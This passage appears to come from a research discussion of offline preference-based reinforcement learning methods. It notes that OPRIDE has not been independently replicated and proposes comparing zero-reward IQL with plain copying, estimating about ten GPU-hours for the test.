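No independent replication seems to have settled this. The 2026 comparison on the Control Suite by Yang, Hsu and colleagues includes OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE, but not OPRIDE. Yang, Hu and colleagues submitted their code with the paper and said they would release it after acceptance. With the code and the original push dataset, someone could compare zero-reward IQL with plain copying. At about an hour per run, five seeds of each would take roughly ten hours on one graphics card.
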